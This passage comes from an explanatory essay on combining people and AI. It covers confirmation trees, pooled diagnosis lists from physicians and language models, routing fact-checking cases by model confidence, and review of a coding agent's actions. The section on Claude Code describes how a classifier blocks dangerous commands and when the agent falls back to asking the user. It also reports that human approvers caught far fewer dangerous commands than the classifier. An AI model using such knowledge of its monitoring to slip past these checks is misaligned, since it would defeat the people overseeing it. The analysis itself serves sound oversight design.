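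So the tree doesn't refute Emanuel's claim about tasks where AI is already well ahead. It makes most sense where the law or the public requires a person to be involved, or where two people already judge every case. European guidelines, for example, recommend two readers for mammograms. The tree would save work in clinics that follow this advice but add work in a clinic with one reader.

Accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker. People who did badly on their own were 17 points more accurate in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point less accurate than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was weak. A hospital could have junior doctors answer first and bring in senior doctors only when there is a disagreement.

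### Adding the answers together

The tree works best when there are only two possible answers. A doctor making a diagnosis may have hundreds to choose from, and two doctors who disagree may both be wrong.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by pooling ranked lists of diagnoses. They took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, each of which listed its five most likely diagnoses. Software then matched different names for the same disease, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one answer.

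Each diagnosis scored one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. These points were multiplied by a weight based on how accurate the source had been on other cases. For instance, a doctor might list pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the AI lists the clot first and heart failure second. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1, the clot 1.5 and heart failure 0.5, so the clot ranks first even though the doctor thought pneumonia more likely.

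Mixed groups of physicians and models did best. Even one physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The physicians could improve on better models because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five did so 55% to 65% of the time. When two sources were both wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to give the same wrong diagnosis. The right diagnosis therefore tended to collect points from more sources than any one wrong diagnosis did.

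This is synergy on a task that Emanuel and his co-authors want to leave to AI. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and physicians helped the best of them least. If a current model missed far fewer diagnoses, physicians would have much less to add. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by running new models on the same cases, since the physicians' answers already exist.

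The platform's editors may also have picked cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many of the simple cases that doctors see every day. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement they found is probably the most that clinics could expect.

Pooling saves no labour, because at least one doctor has to work through each case without the AI's help. It also produces only a list, so somebody still has to decide how to treat the patient. If that decision falls to a doctor who is free to ignore the pooled list, the doctor can wrongly reject it, as with any other advice.

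When there are two possible answers, pooling can be as simple as averaging. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes an AI that looks for a missing brain structure on scans. The paper gave the AI 70% of the weight when paired with junior clinicians and 50% when paired with senior ones. Senior clinicians scored 96.8% alone and 98.1% with the AI. But the AI alone scored 97%, and in a test of 100 cases a one-point gap is about one patient.

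### Sending each case to whoever does better

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest, instead of combining their answers. The chest X-ray study's results suggested dividing cases this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which cases should go to the AI and which to people, and tested this division on fact-checking.

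In the first experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

Call the AI's probability *p*. Accepting whichever answer the AI thinks likelier will be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If *V*(*p*) is the share of such cases that people get right after seeing *p*, a case should go to a person when

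*V*(*p*) > max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

At a probability of 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, so it was worth asking them. At 81%, they were right only about 79% of the time, so the AI did better alone. The best policy was to send people the statements with a probability between 33% and 69% and automate the rest.

A second experiment, with new participants, compared this policy with several others. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

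| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Cases divided, people not shown the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Cases divided, people shown the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people was more accurate than using the AI alone or having people review everything, and it took less than half the human time of full review. Anyone debating only whether to keep or remove the reviewers would have missed the best option. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case.

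An organisation that must have a person make every decision can't use this policy. It would do best to show people the AI's assessment. Showing it as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as giving the exact probability.

Before dividing its cases, a firm needs a sample with known answers. It must use the sample to check that the AI's stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. Then it must measure how often its own staff are right at each level of that confidence, because staff elsewhere may behave differently. For example, the fact-checkers mostly overrated their own knowledge, while the chest radiologists underrated the AI's.

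Overall accuracy is not enough to decide how to combine people and AI. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the people did better on the statements the AI was unsure about and worse on the others. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result showing that a method that combines people and AI using only their overall accuracy generally can't do better than both.

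Routing leaves the AI's confident mistakes unreviewed. If the AI breaks down but stays confident, as the one in the heart-sound experiment appeared to, cases will keep going to it. A firm would also need people to judge a random sample of the automated cases, which uses up some of the time saved.

The best division of cases between people and AI also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. Working alone with web access, the newer model was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5%, and its gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

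When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. On a task like this, people may soon have almost nothing to add to the AI's accuracy, apart from working out the right answers.

### Approving an agent's actions

The arrangements described so far cover the review of one answer at a time. But an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task, and until recently Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before many of them by default.

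In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier, a program that tries to recognise dangerous commands, the default check on Claude Code's actions for most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites users' 97% approval rate for permission requests as one reason for the change.

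That figure alone doesn't show careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Judging the quality of review requires knowing whether users reject the harmful requests.

The software blog Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

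Brandwine described this kind of decline. But boredom can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Perhaps they couldn't tell what a command would do from reading it, or they were careless because the code wasn't theirs.

A catch rate alone can't show that automatic checking is better, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. Anthropic says automatic checking matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company benefits when its agent runs longer without interruption, so an outside test would be useful. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that keeping these approvals as the main safeguard would be hard to justify.

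Users seem to pay more attention to plans. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which somewhat supports Mitchell and colleagues' idea of grouping steps into something a person can read. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or would prefer another approach, so the high rejection rate shows that they are reading the plans but doesn't show that they are catching errors.

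According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an earlier Anthropic study, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work alone for longer and stepping in when something looks unusual.

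These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. They may have learned where their attention is useful, but the figures don't show whether they prevent more damage. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, which would leave the experienced group more trusting. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some newcomers may have used it only because they hadn't found the setting to change it.

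Many programmers review the finished code rather than each command. A firm's developers might use AI to make twice as many code changes without the firm later reversing a larger share of them.

A steady share of reversed code changes would be mildly reassuring about the combination of AI and whatever review the firm had. It wouldn't show that the reviewers were responsible, because the AI might have written code that needed little correction. A firm also reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, so hidden security flaws wouldn't appear in the figure. And if the share stays the same while output doubles, the number of reversed changes doubles too. To find out what the reviewers contributed, the firm would have to let some comparable changes through without review.

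### Deciding first, and paying for it

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is probably the easiest of these changes. The evidence that it helps on its own is weak, though it resembles half of a confirmation tree. In the heart-sound experiment, it didn't help doctors resist a failing AI.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer may not help them accept good advice. Reviewers worked this way in five of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Across the full collection, people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. A reviewer who has already decided has to judge their own work, and many people are reluctant to admit they were wrong. In a confirmation tree, somebody else settles the disagreement.

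Another approach is to train the AI on different information. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes work better with a person if it was trained on information the person doesn't already have. The person would then be less likely to count the same evidence twice. The drawback is that the firm would have a worse AI whenever nobody was available to work with it.

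More review can also take more time than preventing the errors is worth. In the clinic example with unrelated mistakes, the confirmation tree got 28 more cases right than the AI alone but needed 1,260 human decisions, or 45 for each error avoided. At two minutes per decision, a doctor would spend an hour and a half on each avoided error. A hospital would gladly spend that time to avoid a missed cancer, but a shop would not spend it to avoid missorting a customer email.

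Dividing the cases takes less work, but it too becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. With GPT-4o, the fact-checkers would have judged 455 of every 1,000 statements to prevent about 23 errors, or 20 checks per error. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would judge 139 to prevent about four, or 35 checks per error. At about 45 seconds per check, preventing one error with GPT-5.6 Sol would take roughly 26 minutes. A newspaper might think that reasonable before it accuses somebody of fraud, but probably not before it publishes a trivia quiz.
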